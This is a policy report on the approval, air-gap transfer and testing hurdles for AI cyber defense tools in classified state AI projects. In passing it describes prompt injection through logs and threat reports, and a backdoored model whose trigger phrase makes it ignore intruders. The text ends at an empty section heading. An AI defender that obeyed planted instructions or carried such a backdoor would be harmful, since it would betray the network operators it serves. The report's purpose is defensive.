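# Constraints on deploying AI cyber defenses inside classified and air-gapped state projects

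## What AI cyber defense needs and how classified networks are built

AI cyber defense is the use of artificial intelligence to find and patch flaws in software, and to detect and respond to intrusions. Skilled people used to do nearly all of this by hand. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, now do much of it faster, and the private labs that train them can use them to defend their own systems before anyone else has access. But when a government builds advanced AI on classified networks, those networks are deliberately isolated from the internet, new tools need official approval before anyone may run them there, and the best models usually belong to a company.

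A state AI project (a program to build advanced AI that a government owns, runs or tightly controls) may therefore be slower than a private lab to defend itself with AI. This would matter most if a rival state wanted to sabotage the project, not just copy its work. A saboteur could corrupt the training data, tamper with the code that runs the training, or attack the data center's power and cooling. Some of that damage would be obvious within minutes, but sabotage that made the model only slightly worse would look much like an ordinary disappointing training run, and the project could lose months before anyone suspected an intruder.

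Attackers face no approval process. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a mid-2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), most assessments hold that China already has models with comparable hacking skills or will have them in slightly less than a year. CSIS also repeats a report that Mythos, a model Anthropic revealed in spring 2026, was able to breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems in hours.

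A project that adopts new tools slowly can still be well defended, though. An isolated network gives an attacker fewer ways in, so a project with year-old tools and effective isolation may be safer than a private lab with this month's tools and thousands of machines on the internet. Slow adoption does harm when the isolation fails or when the intruder was inside from the start.

### Four jobs and what they consume

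All four defensive jobs require a running model. A private company can send its code or logs over the internet to the model developer's servers and get an answer in seconds. A network with no connection to the internet can't do this, so someone has to install the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on hardware inside the network. The government needs further permission from the developer to do this with a closed model, but not with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

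A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, more than a single current AI chip holds in memory. Running one copy therefore requires a server with several chips, and serious defensive work requires many copies running at once.

Finding flaws takes larger bursts of computing power than any other defensive job. The model reads the source code, guesses where an error might be, writes an input that ought to trigger it, and runs the program in a sealed test environment to check the guess. It repeats this thousands of times. Besides the model, the job needs a test copy of the system and the source code, although a model can work from the compiled program with more effort. Vendors of commercial software can do all of this outside the classified network and ship the repair. But if custom software exists only on a classified network, a model has to run on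 that network to search it.

Patching has a similar split. CSIS distinguishes general-purpose patches, which many organizations can share, from bespoke repairs for particular flaws. Writing either kind is often quicker than the work that follows. Engineers must rebuild the program, check that the repair has not broken something else, and install it on machines that are in use. The AI therefore needs a build system, a set of tests, and either the authority to change running software or a person who has that authority. CSIS reports that some experts warn AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10 percent of cases, which is a good reason to keep a person in that role.

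To detect an intrusion, a model needs logs of who logged in, which programs started, and which machines exchanged data. It compares these logs with the network's normal behavior and with attackers' known methods. Attackers change servers and rewrite malicious programs, sometimes within days, so a detector that relies on last quarter's threat data will miss the new versions, although one that looks for unusual behavior is less affected. Detection therefore needs a steady supply of new threat data. It also needs computing power around the clock. Logs from a classified network are themselves sensitive, so they can't be sent to an outside model.

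Response depends above all on permission to act. The useful actions are simple: disconnect a machine, cancel a password, block a connection, or restore a clean copy. A model can choose among them in seconds, but that speed is of little use if the model must then wait until morning for an officer's approval. Officials have real reasons to withhold permission. CSIS describes attackers planting text that a defensive AI treats as an instruction, causing it to hand over private information or work against its owner. On a cluster that is training a large model, even an ordinary false alarm could halt the run if the AI disconnects the wrong machine.

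Private industry has not finished this work either. In mid-2026, CSIS found that the strongest results still came from controlled or pilot settings, with little deployment at scale. The private sector is still advancing, but its lead over a state project that trails it looks larger in laboratory demonstrations than in daily practice.

### Classification levels, compartments and Impact Levels

Most public evidence on classified networks is American, so this section starts with the American terms. The US government sorts sensitive information into three main levels, which the German broadcaster DW lists as Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The level depends on how much disclosure would harm national security, with Secret meaning serious damage and Top Secret meaning exceptionally grave damage. In practice, Secret and Top Secret information each have their own networks.

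Some classified information is kept in compartments, which are open only to people approved for them by name, whatever their clearance. The two main families in the United States are Sensitive Compartmented Information, which mostly protects intelligence sources and methods, and special access programs, which often protect weapons and operations. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the current cybersecurity policy for systems that handle classified information, treats "Top Secret Collateral" (Top Secret material outside any compartment) separately from the compartmented and special access levels when it orders a review of cloud services. An AI defender working at the Top Secret level therefore faces many separately restricted areas rather than a single open network.

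Under US law, computer systems that handle classified information or support military and intelligence missions are national security systems. An interagency committee sets their minimum security requirements under NSPM-12. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence and code-making agency, is their "National Manager" and can issue emergency directives when a threat appears.

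The Pentagon also has a scale for cloud computing, called the Impact Levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines them in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). The guide refers repeatedly to NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, and SIPRNet, its Secret one.

| Impact Level | Data | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and low-sensitivity unclassified data | The internet |
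| 4 | Unclassified data under legal handling controls | NIPRNet for most military users |
| 5 | The same, plus unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet for most military users |
| 6 | Classified data up to Secret | SIPRNet or other approved circuits |
| 7 | Data above Secret | Outside the DISA guide |

DISA's guide has no Impact Level 7, because its scale stops at Secret and leaves anything higher to other policies. Yet the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (May 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, refers to both Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. A claim that a model is cleared for "IL7" is therefore harder to check against published requirements than the same claim about Level 6.

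At Level 6, the provider must dedicate the entire infrastructure to government use and keep it separate from its other infrastructure. DISA nonetheless expects the result to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial cloud. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes one such copy, Azure Government Secret, which is operated by cleared US citizens and connects directly to SIPRNet from three regions more than 500 miles apart. The similarity helps with AI defense because a tool built for the commercial cloud should need little rewriting. But the copy does not update automatically when the original does, so someone has to transfer each new version.

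### A separate network, an encrypted link, an air gap

Classified networks differ in ways that determine how an AI tool can reach them and stay up to date, but people often loosely call them all "air-gapped".

A separate network has its own computers and switches and no direct route to the internet. This is easy to arrange within a single base or office, but governments seldom lay private cable all the way between distant sites. Instead, they encrypt the classified traffic with approved devices and send it over shared lines. Anyone who taps a line gets unreadable data, but the sites are still connected, so an intruder at one can try to reach the other. Large classified networks usually have separate machines at each site and encrypted links between sites.

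Strictly speaking, a system is air-gapped only if it has no network connection to less trusted networks. Data gets in or out only when a person carries it, typically on a disk or another portable device. A large Secret network such as SIPRNet is not air-gapped as a whole, because it exchanges some data with less classified networks. It does this through cross-domain solutions, which are approved devices or systems that filter what passes between networks of different classification. The NSA director tests and approves these products under NSPM-12. The memorandum also allows for separating classification levels within a single system, so software sometimes enforces the boundary between them.

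The type of network affects how many copies of the model a defender must run. On a connected classified network, one large cloud can serve a model to hundreds of sites, and an update to that copy reaches all of them. A truly air-gapped laboratory needs its own weights, chips and staff. Its air gap is the strongest barrier to attackers, but it is also the main reason the defender's AI falls out of date, because someone must carry in each update to the threat data on a disk.

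### Three forms of state AI project

A state AI project could take several institutional forms, and the form affects which of these burdens it carries.

The most familiar setting is a government laboratory, where the state owns the machines and sets every rule. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, shows the scale of the hardware involved. In July 2026 its parent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), unveiled plans for two new supercomputers there, Mission and Vision. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, according to NNSA (2026). A laboratory like this can give its defenders full access to its own code and logs. It probably lacks a frontier model of its own, so it must get one from a company and then put it through government approval.

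A private lab working under government security rules, by contrast, already has the model and the engineers who know it best. The rules slow it only to the extent that they move its work into classified facilities or require approval for each change. Companies are now building such facilities. Amazon's cloud division has opened a Secret-level cloud for contractors' own classified work (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). The cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centers accredited for compartmented intelligence (Constantin 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

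The remaining form is a state-directed national company, which is legally a business with its own networks and staff but gets its goals, and perhaps its money, from the government. Such a company might not need the formal approval that an agency does. But it might face political rules about whose models and software it may use, and a ban on foreign tools could delay it more than any security review.

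Real programs mix these forms. The largest American example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on November 24, 2025, to apply AI to scientific research. Under the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Energy Department runs a shared platform of supercomputers, secure cloud computing and federal datasets, where researchers train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department must meet classification, supply-chain and federal cybersecurity requirements in operating the platform. Government laboratories do much of the work, but private firms supply many of the tools. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors.

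Genesis aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists 297 research projects across 369 institutions after the first year, including one that applies AI to designing and licensing nuclear plants and another meant to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in a day. These goals are more ordinary than building superhuman AI, although the order's opening lines can suggest otherwise by describing a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and likening the effort to the Manhattan Project. The fact sheet uses "Super Intelligence" only as a label for this work. Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use the term in place of "AI", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

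The secure computing facilities planned in 2026 include the CoreWeave and Leidos project and the high-security AI computing sites for which Trump requested a roadmap in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Those sites would give military and intelligence agencies the computing power to run advanced AI. The planned facilities and Genesis are the closest public examples of where a government project to build superhuman AI might be housed and which rules would probably apply to it, though they do not amount to such a project themselves.

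### Where delay can arise

A new AI model from a private lab must go through four stages before it can protect a classified network. First, the government must get access to the model, which depends on the developer's terms, the government's own bans and the supply of chips. Second, an official must approve it, formally accepting the risk of running it. Third, staff must transfer the weights across the network's boundary, and keep transferring updates and threat data afterward. Fourth, the conditions of use determine whether the model may read the code and logs in each compartment and whether it may act on what it finds. If it may not read the logs, it cannot detect anything. The adoption lag is the time from when a capability first exists to when it works on a given network. Some stages can overlap, so the lag may be shorter than the sum of their lengths.

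## How a new security tool gets permission to run on a classified network

An authority to operate (ATO) is the US government's formal approval to run a system. Officials grant it through the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), followed an imaginary drone system through this process to work out why a decade of reform had done so little to speed it up. An AI cyber defense tool would face the same steps. Suppose a company has built one around a frontier model to read the logs of a military network classified Secret, investigate suspicious activity and disconnect machines when necessary.

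An ATO covers a particular system used for a particular mission, along with the people who run it and the procedures they follow. If another unit wants the same tool for a different job, it needs its own ATO. Carroll found that program managers and vendors often wrongly assume that an approved cloud or an earlier customer's ATO clears their product everywhere.

### Finding a sponsor, an official and a place to run

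The company first needs a government office that wants the tool and will take it through the process. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, said that some Army organizations wouldn't talk to a vendor without an ATO, according to DefenseScoop's *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (2026). A new vendor may therefore need an ATO before an office will help it get one.

The sponsoring office then looks for an authorizing official, the senior leader with the power to grant the ATO. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, each responsible for an area such as aircraft, finance or logistics. A tool that monitors a whole network might fit several of these areas or none. Offices have no accessible directory, so they ask around, and some look for an official with a reputation for demanding less paperwork. Even after finding the right official, an office may have to wait.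 Carroll reports that at least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced a backlog of more than a year.

If the network holds compartmented intelligence, the tool also needs an authorization to operate (ATO) from an intelligence official. An outside program manager may be unable to reach the intelligence agencies' directories because the agencies keep them on secure networks.

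The tool also needs a platform to run on. Some government and commercial platforms already have approval for shared defenses such as firewalls, logging and user accounts. Software designed for one of these platforms can inherit more than 80 percent of the safeguards it needs. A tool that needs its own chips inside an air-gapped laboratory will probably inherit fewer, because an official must approve those machines too. Any cross-domain device that brings in updates needs separate approval. The developers will also want a test copy of the system without classified data, and that copy also requires an authorization to operate (ATO).

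### The seven steps

*Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) maps the formal process using official documents and 17 interviews with military and civilian staff, mostly in the Air Force and Navy. Details vary by office, but the outline is the same.

| Step | Who does most of the work | What results |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | System owner and authorizing official, under their organization's rules | A statement of the system's purpose, with a first risk assessment |
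| Categorize | System owner and authorizing official | A rating of how much harm a failure could do |
| Select controls | Program office and authorizing official | A list of required safeguards |
| Implement controls | Contractor | A System Security Plan and evidence for each safeguard |
| Assess controls | Government or outside assessors | A Security Assessment Report |
| Authorize | Authorizing official | A signed memo with conditions and an expiry date |
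| Monitor | Program office and security staff | Regular scans, updated documents and reviews of changes |

During preparation, the sponsor has to find out what the authorizing official expects, which can take months. Officials use different templates, and some keep them on portals that outsiders need special credentials to open. Carroll found blank forms marked as controlled information, and unclassified paperwork that was available only on classified systems.

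The imaginary tool should be easy to categorize, since anything that handles Secret logs belongs to a national security system. The unclassified test copy is harder to categorize. Many teams secure their test copies to the higher standard anyway, because switching to it halfway through would cost more.

NIST's catalog contains more than 1,000 controls, or security requirements, and several hundred apply to a typical military or intelligence system. Some authorizing officials sign once a small set of critical controls is in place and let the rest follow. Others want every control finished first, because they fear the program will stop spending on security once it has its ATO.

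The contractor then builds the safeguards and records them in eMASS, the Pentagon's compliance database. Porchia and Finkenstadt count 17 eMASS tasks that the team must do in order, which take from weeks to more than six months. Contractors could often generate the evidence automatically, but many submit fixed documents because assessors are used to them. By the time an official opens the package, it may describe an older version of the tool.

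Assessments vary widely in quality. An assessment can be a phone call, a review of the paperwork or a physical audit. Some assessors still ask cloud providers for documents about hardware that the customer doesn't have. An outside contractor may do the assessment, but only a government official may accept the risk.

The main queue in the formal process is for that official's approval. One authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. Officials can't know every technology in the queue, so a package in a familiar format tends to pass more easily, however secure the system is. If a document is missing, the package goes back and the wait starts again. Carroll also points out that the incentives are lopsided, because a breach can hurt the official who approved a system, but nobody holds the official responsible for a delay.

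An ATO can last up to three years, though an official may limit it to one if the program's funding is uncertain. Continuous monitoring, a formal requirement since 2014, should keep the approval up to date. In practice, many officials return to a system only when its ATO is about to expire.

### Varying behavior, new versions and high privileges

Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, so an assessor can test a safeguard once and record the result. A language model may investigate the same alert differently each time, so the assessor has to repeat each test many times and estimate how often the tool fails. If the tool makes no dangerous mistakes in *n* independent runs, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a dangerous mistake.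 The result applies only to situations like those in the test, and an attacker will look for others.

The Army is starting to build tools for this. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January on a $6.3 million agreement for GUARD, a prototype meant to detect unpredictable behavior in AI systems. The U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* describes an in-house platform that runs red-team tests, which are authorized attacks on models to find their weaknesses.

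Assessors also need new skills. Knowing how to complete a compliance package doesn't help them judge a model's training data, and some of the usual evidence can't exist for a model. The Pentagon is now making AI a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*).

Updates are also a problem because a significant change to a system can send it back to the authorizing official, and the rules don't define "significant" precisely. According to Carroll, a program manager must either install the update and hope the official agrees that it was minor, or hold it for months. Program managers face this choice often with AI. If a developer releases a new model every four months, three more will have appeared by the end of a year-long approval.

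New weights could change the tool's behavior in any situation, even if the surrounding code stays the same, so there is a good argument for treating them as a significant change. New threat data can also cause harm, though it looks safer. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released faulty detection data that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, although the company had not changed the program itself. Porchia and Finkenstadt list as an open research question whether officials could certify part of a model update without reviewing the whole system again.

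The tool's ability to disconnect machines may be the hardest part to approve, because it requires administrator rights. Human security teams already face resistance when they ask for these rights. Without deep knowledge of an application, they can cause the kind of outage they are supposed to prevent. An AI agent could cause one in seconds, and an attacker might steer it with planted instructions.

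An official could limit this risk by approving the tool in stages. The tool might start by reading logs and making recommendations, then get permission to block connections, and later to disconnect machines. But each stage gives the tool new powers, so each may need a new approval.

### How long approval takes

Carroll looked for baseline figures in public and internal government records and found none, either for the whole process or for single steps. The published durations also don't all measure the same thing, because program managers tend to count from the contract award, while authorizing officials count from the arrival of a complete package.

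Some of the longer times come from a survey of 200 Pentagon decision-makers involved in ATOs, which appears in *Policy says move faster*, sponsored content from Second Front Systems. Second Front commissioned the survey and sells a platform that speeds up approval, so it had an interest in finding that the normal process is slow. The shortest time comes from *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours* (Wills, 2026), Army Cyber Command's account of its own automated checks.

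| Source | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Porchia and Finkenstadt | The typical process | 6 to 18 months, sometimes 24 |
| Second Front Systems | Survey of 200 Pentagon decision-makers | 12 to 18 months or longer, none under 6 |
| Carroll, citing a cybersecurity firm | 20 projects in several federal organizations | Up to 36 months |
| Porchia and Finkenstadt | The Air Force's Fast Track ATO | As little as 5 weeks |
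| Wills | Army Cyber Command's automated checks | An average of 2 hours, down from 7 months |

The short and long times can both be right. Carroll writes that nearly every claim of a very fast ATO comes from a program that already knew its authorizing official and had paid for automated checks. A company with a new AI tool and no government contacts should expect a time closer to those in the top three rows, plus the months it spends looking for an official. None of these figures is specific to AI tools, which could take longer for the reasons above.

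### What reform has changed

The oldest idea for saving time is reciprocity, in which one agency accepts security testing or approval already done by another. In the defense act for fiscal 2023, Congress wrote reciprocity into law for unclassified cloud services. Two years later, Congress told the military services to develop a policy for accepting each other's security analysis. The Pentagon published a reciprocity playbook in 2024.

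In practice, an official who wants to reuse an authorization to operate (ATO) must first learn that it exists, because the databases aren't searchable across organizations. The official who granted it must then approve access by hand. Even then, the official seeking to reuse it may want different controls or dislike the granting official's methods. Many programs give up and start a new package.

In Second Front's survey, 97 percent of respondents thought more reciprocity would shorten approval, but 44 percent called automatic reciprocity largely "aspirational" and 9 percent called it impossible. Matt Conner, a Second Front executive who used to be an authorizing official, described the attitude as "If we didn't do it, I don't trust it."

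Continuous ATO has done more, at least for software that already has approval. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, introduced it in 2018. The official approves the process by which a team builds, checks and releases its software, so updates that go through it need no separate approval. Under criteria from 2024, a team must monitor its controls continuously, defend the system actively and build security checks into development.

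A continuous authorization to operate (ATO) could suit AI tools well, because a team could put each new model through a fixed set of tests and install it only if it passed. The authorizing official would first have to agree that the tests were good enough, and a continuous ATO does not speed up the initial approval.

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the old checklists. Its ten principles include automation, critical controls and reciprocity. Carroll calls it the most comprehensive reform so far, but in August 2026 she thought it was too recent to judge. She expects it to help most with cloud software that fits neatly into existing platforms, and is less sure it will help with new kinds of AI system.

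Congress also tried to change the incentives through Section 1521 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, which requires deadlines for authorizing officials, written reasons for delays and a way to appeal. The deadlines cover "cloud-hosted platforms, services, and applications", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), so they may not apply to a tool that runs on a laboratory's own air-gapped machines. The section also applies only to the Pentagon, not to the intelligence agencies or the Energy Department, which runs the Genesis Mission and owns the nuclear weapons laboratories. But Carroll says approval can be quicker in the intelligence agencies, which have flatter organizations and a single process.

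Another provision of the act, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), could add to the work of getting a tool approved. It requires the secretary of defense to write security rules for contractors that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The strictest rules must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. The secretary must also weigh the benefits of the rules against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

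Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the rules, only for a progress report due on June 16, 2026. The law firm notes that the Pentagon took years to finish an earlier set of contractor security rules. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" for fiscal 2027, which suggests that some lawmakers still find approval too slow.

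The Pentagon's software guidance of September 2026 encourages developers to use AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that AI-written code counts as "unverified input" and must go through the same security tests as any other code. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical for security or safety, so some patches from a defensive model would have to wait for a reviewer. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, which should at least help an authorizing official see what has changed.

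Project Gatekeeper, which the Army launched on October 23, 2026, deals with the earliest part of the process, where Carroll found that other reforms had done almost nothing. Vendors can submit code for automated checks before they have a contract, and the Army wants to return results within minutes. Mitchell (2026) reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that vendors needed a Pentagon identity card to log in at launch. The Army plans to open the system to the public.

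Chiulli said on November 20 that Gatekeeper would get AI models in the next quarter, starting with OpenAI's, although early coverage had described it as already using AI. Code that passes Gatekeeper moves to an unclassified environment at Impact Level 5, according to *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* (Harper, 2026), so a tool for a Secret network would need further steps. The vendor would also still need a sponsor. Neither Mitchell nor Harper says how many vendors have passed.

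### The case for review, and whether AI can shorten it

Delay can itself be dangerous. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of faulty software while fixes were "sitting on the shelf" waiting for an authorization to operate (ATO). An employee of Amazon's cloud division told her that the long process can also keep more secure designs out of the company's Secret and Top Secret clouds.

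Review can catch serious defects. One of the few public examples is the Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform, which combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). In September 2025, an internal Army memo rated an early prototype "very high risk". The Army could not control which data each user saw or monitor what users did, and one application had 25 high-severity flaws. The Army later said it had mitigated the problems.

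A defensive tool deserves at least as much suspicion. It has access to much of the network and permission to change it, so an attacker who controlled it would need little else. The Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon, proposed dropping the review before deployment and making vendors pay if something went wrong. Carroll rejects this because no fine can undo a leak of sensitive data. Her argument is even stronger for a project with model weights to protect, because a rival who stole them once could keep them forever.

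AI could probably take over much of the paperwork at little risk. It can draft the evidence for each control and put it in the format an official prefers, and a person can check the result. Scanning code is also promising. Army Cyber Command's automated checks take about five minutes, although Wills doesn't say that they use AI. The same group once waited six months for a security review of a one-line change to a COVID-19 contact tracing app.

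Carroll would go further and replace the rest of the checklist with continuous red-team testing by AI agents once a system met a published list of critical controls. This would give officials more current information than a report that might be three years old. She acknowledges that staff might trust the AI too readily, but argues that many assessors already complete checklists without understanding the technology.

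She is more cautious about a related idea, an AI agent that collects security assessments from across the government so that officials can reuse them. Its database would be an obvious target because it would list the weaknesses of many systems. She would try it first on low-impact unclassified systems and never use it for nuclear command and control.

Automated review has particular weaknesses when the product is itself an AI tool. A code scanner can examine the software around a model, but most of the model's behavior comes from its weights, which nobody can read line by line. A tool could pass every code check and still follow an instruction that an attacker had planted in a log. If the reviewing model and the tool come from the same developer, the reviewing model may miss flaws that it shares with the tool. A dishonest vendor could also use instant feedback to keep changing malicious code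 until it passed.

The Army could measure some of these risks by planting known flaws in test packages, giving the same packages to human assessors and an AI reviewer, and counting the flaws each missed. The figures it has published so far are about speed. Even with a perfect AI reviewer, the sponsor would still have to find an authorizing official, who by law must be a government employee, and that official would still have to decide whether to accept the risk.

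## Moving models, threat data and patches across an air gap

Approval lets a tool run on a classified network, but someone still has to bring it inside and keep bringing in new weights, threat data and patches. Security staff call the more highly classified of two networks the high side and the other the low side. The checks differ by direction because data going to the high side may carry malicious software, while data going to the low side may carry secrets.

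### Disks, diodes and guards

Procedures for carrying discs and USB drives across a true air gap vary. A careful one starts on an unclassified computer, where a staff member downloads the file and checks its digital signature, which shows who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since. A separate scanning station runs several antivirus programs on the file and copies it to a blank disc, and a second person approves and logs the transfer. On the other side of the gap, another station scans the disc before anyone opens the file.

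The stations should reject any file type that isn't on an approved list and any encrypted archive the scanners can't open. They should also reject unfamiliar USB devices, because a device that looks like a storage drive can act as a keyboard and type commands. If a file passes, the high side gets an exact copy, including anything malicious the scanners missed. The disc normally stays inside, since staff must treat it as classified once it has been in a classified computer.

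Transferring files on removable media depends on people following every step every time, and infected drives have carried several well-known intrusions into isolated networks. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), lists fewer malware infections and leaks from removable media among the reasons to install an approved device instead.

One such device is a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. Usually, an optical fiber connects a light source on the low side to a light sensor on the high side. The high side has nothing that could send light back, so no software fault or stolen password can reverse the flow. A laboratory that installs a diode no longer has a strict air gap, though it keeps much of the protection.

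Most network software needs a reply to what it sends, so a diode needs a helper computer at each end. The low-side helper accepts the file, sends the replies and streams the data across. The high-side helper reassembles the file but can't request missing pieces, so the low side has to send extra data for repairing errors or send the whole file twice.

A diode controls only the direction of the data, so malicious files pass through it just as clean ones do unless a filter at either end catches them. Malware that gets in can't send secrets back through the diode, but an attacker who controls the low side could keep sending the malware commands.

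A guard is a cross-domain solution that inspects and filters what it passes, often in both directions. It ends the incoming connection, extracts the file or message, and identifies the actual format rather than relying on the file name. Then it checks the contents against the rules for that format, and blocks any format it has no rules for. With a document, it may remove hidden text and macros (small programs stored in the file), build a new document from what remains, and send only the new document to the high side. For files leaving the high side, a guard can also check classification labels, search for forbidden words and hold the file for a human reviewer.

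According to Adam, a guard connects networks at different security levels that would otherwise exchange nothing, and it allows only a few services, such as email and file transfer. A firewall instead connects networks at the same level and blocks unwanted traffic.

The most common cross-domain devices are access solutions, which let a person on the high side operate a low-side computer but don't transfer files. Keystrokes and mouse movements go down, and a picture of the screen comes back. An analyst could use one to ask the newest commercial model about a published software flaw. But typing in a line from a classified log would leak it to the low side, so an access solution can't replace a model on the high side.

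### Raise the Bar

The NSA's requirements for cross-domain devices, known as Raise the Bar, cover design, development, testing and use, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The detailed standards are on restricted government sites. Adam says they apply to every cross-domain solution that the US government operates or sells to foreign militaries, and that the NSA revises them every year.

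Vendors describe some of the rules in public. Owl Cyber Defense, which sells cross-domain devices, writes in *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* that developers must build each transfer and filtering function independently, so that one mistake doesn't defeat them all, and must leave no way around the security checks. Its *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* says that the requirements had made designs more complex, which affected cost and performance, and would drive some vendors out of the market.

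A transfer device must be on the NSA's baseline list before anyone can deploy it on the Pentagon's networks. To get on the list, it must pass a security assessment in an approved laboratory. A full assessment covers every feature, including those the customer doesn't plan to use. If the developer changes the device later, a laboratory tests the changes, and testers may also examine it at the site where it will operate. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that its X-ARBITOR transfer device went through months of laboratory testing before it made the list.

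Adam estimates that developing a new device takes 2 to 5 years or more and costs millions of dollars. Buying a listed device and giving it new filtering rules is usually much quicker. However, few existing guards are likely to have rules for a terabyte of model weights. A project that wanted its guard to do more than copy the file might have to modify the device and send it back for testing, and by then the developer could have released another model.

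Installing the guard requires more approvals. Several authorizing officials may have to consent to a connection, and compartmented networks can have a separate process. The guard then needs a new accreditation each year and patches that only its vendor can supply. Adam says authorizing officials are pushing offices to replace local devices with shared services run by DISA and some cloud providers. That should reduce the work, although an isolated laboratory may not be able to use a shared service.

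### A patch, a threat feed and a trillion parameters

A guard can't take a software patch apart and rebuild it as it would a document, because changing a single byte would break the patch's signature. It can only verify the signature, scan the file and pass it on whole. A valid signature doesn't prove that the patch is safe, because an attacker may have broken into the company that signed it. Staff therefore install the patch on a test copy of the system first. They may find that it needs software that nobody brought across, or that the installer tries to contact the vendor's website. Either problem requires another transfer.

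Threat indicators suit a guard much better. A typical feed lists internet addresses, website names and digital fingerprints of malicious files, each in a fixed format. A common type of fingerprint has exactly 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. A guard can check every field against a rule like this and drop any record that fails. Once the rules are in place, the feed can run continuously through a diode.

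The threat data that crosses an air gap most easily may be the least useful. A list of hostile internet addresses does little for a network with no internet connection. An AI defender would learn more from a written account of how an attacker moves between machines, but free text has no fixed format to check. An attacker could plant instructions for the AI in such a report, and a filter that looks for malware would probably miss them. A person could read each report before it crosses, which would add some delay, or a separate model that can do nothing else could reduce it to a fixed set of fields.

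Model weights are far larger than a patch or a threat feed, though the sizes of the patch and feed in this comparison are assumed. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes up 8 trillion bits, which would take about 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

| Cargo | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
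| A day's threat indicators | 100 megabytes | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds |
| A software patch | 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |

These are minimum times, and a diode that sends everything twice would double them. On the slow link, one new model a month would use nearly a third of the capacity, so urgent patches would need priority. A developer could sometimes send only an add-on that adjusts an older model. An add-on one-hundredth the size of the full model would cross the slow link in 2.2 hours.

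Some checks on the weights are quick. A computer that reads a gigabyte per second can calculate the file's fingerprint in about 17 minutes and compare it with the one the developer published. It can also check the file's format. Some older formats can hide code that runs when someone loads the file, while newer ones hold only numbers and a short description of how to arrange them.

Filtering a model's files doesn't show how the model will behave. Designers of a document filter know what a harmless document looks like, but they have no similar standard for model weights, because nearly any number is acceptable. Someone who tampered with the training could make the model ignore intruders whenever a certain phrase appeared in a log, and the weights would still look ordinary. The only practical check is to run the model and try to make it fail. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would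 take 3,000 runs without a failure, or 25 hours if each run lasted ten minutes and the team ran 20 at a time. Designing the tests and judging the results would probably take people much longer, and even thousands of runs could miss the secret phrase.

Inspection is therefore the bottleneck on a fast link. On a slow link, the bottleneck could be bandwidth, but a project can avoid this by carrying the weights in on a disk. It can also save time by testing the model on the low side while the file is in transit, since a matching fingerprint proves that both sides have the same model. Only tests that use classified logs have to wait until the file arrives.

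### Sending logs and crash reports out

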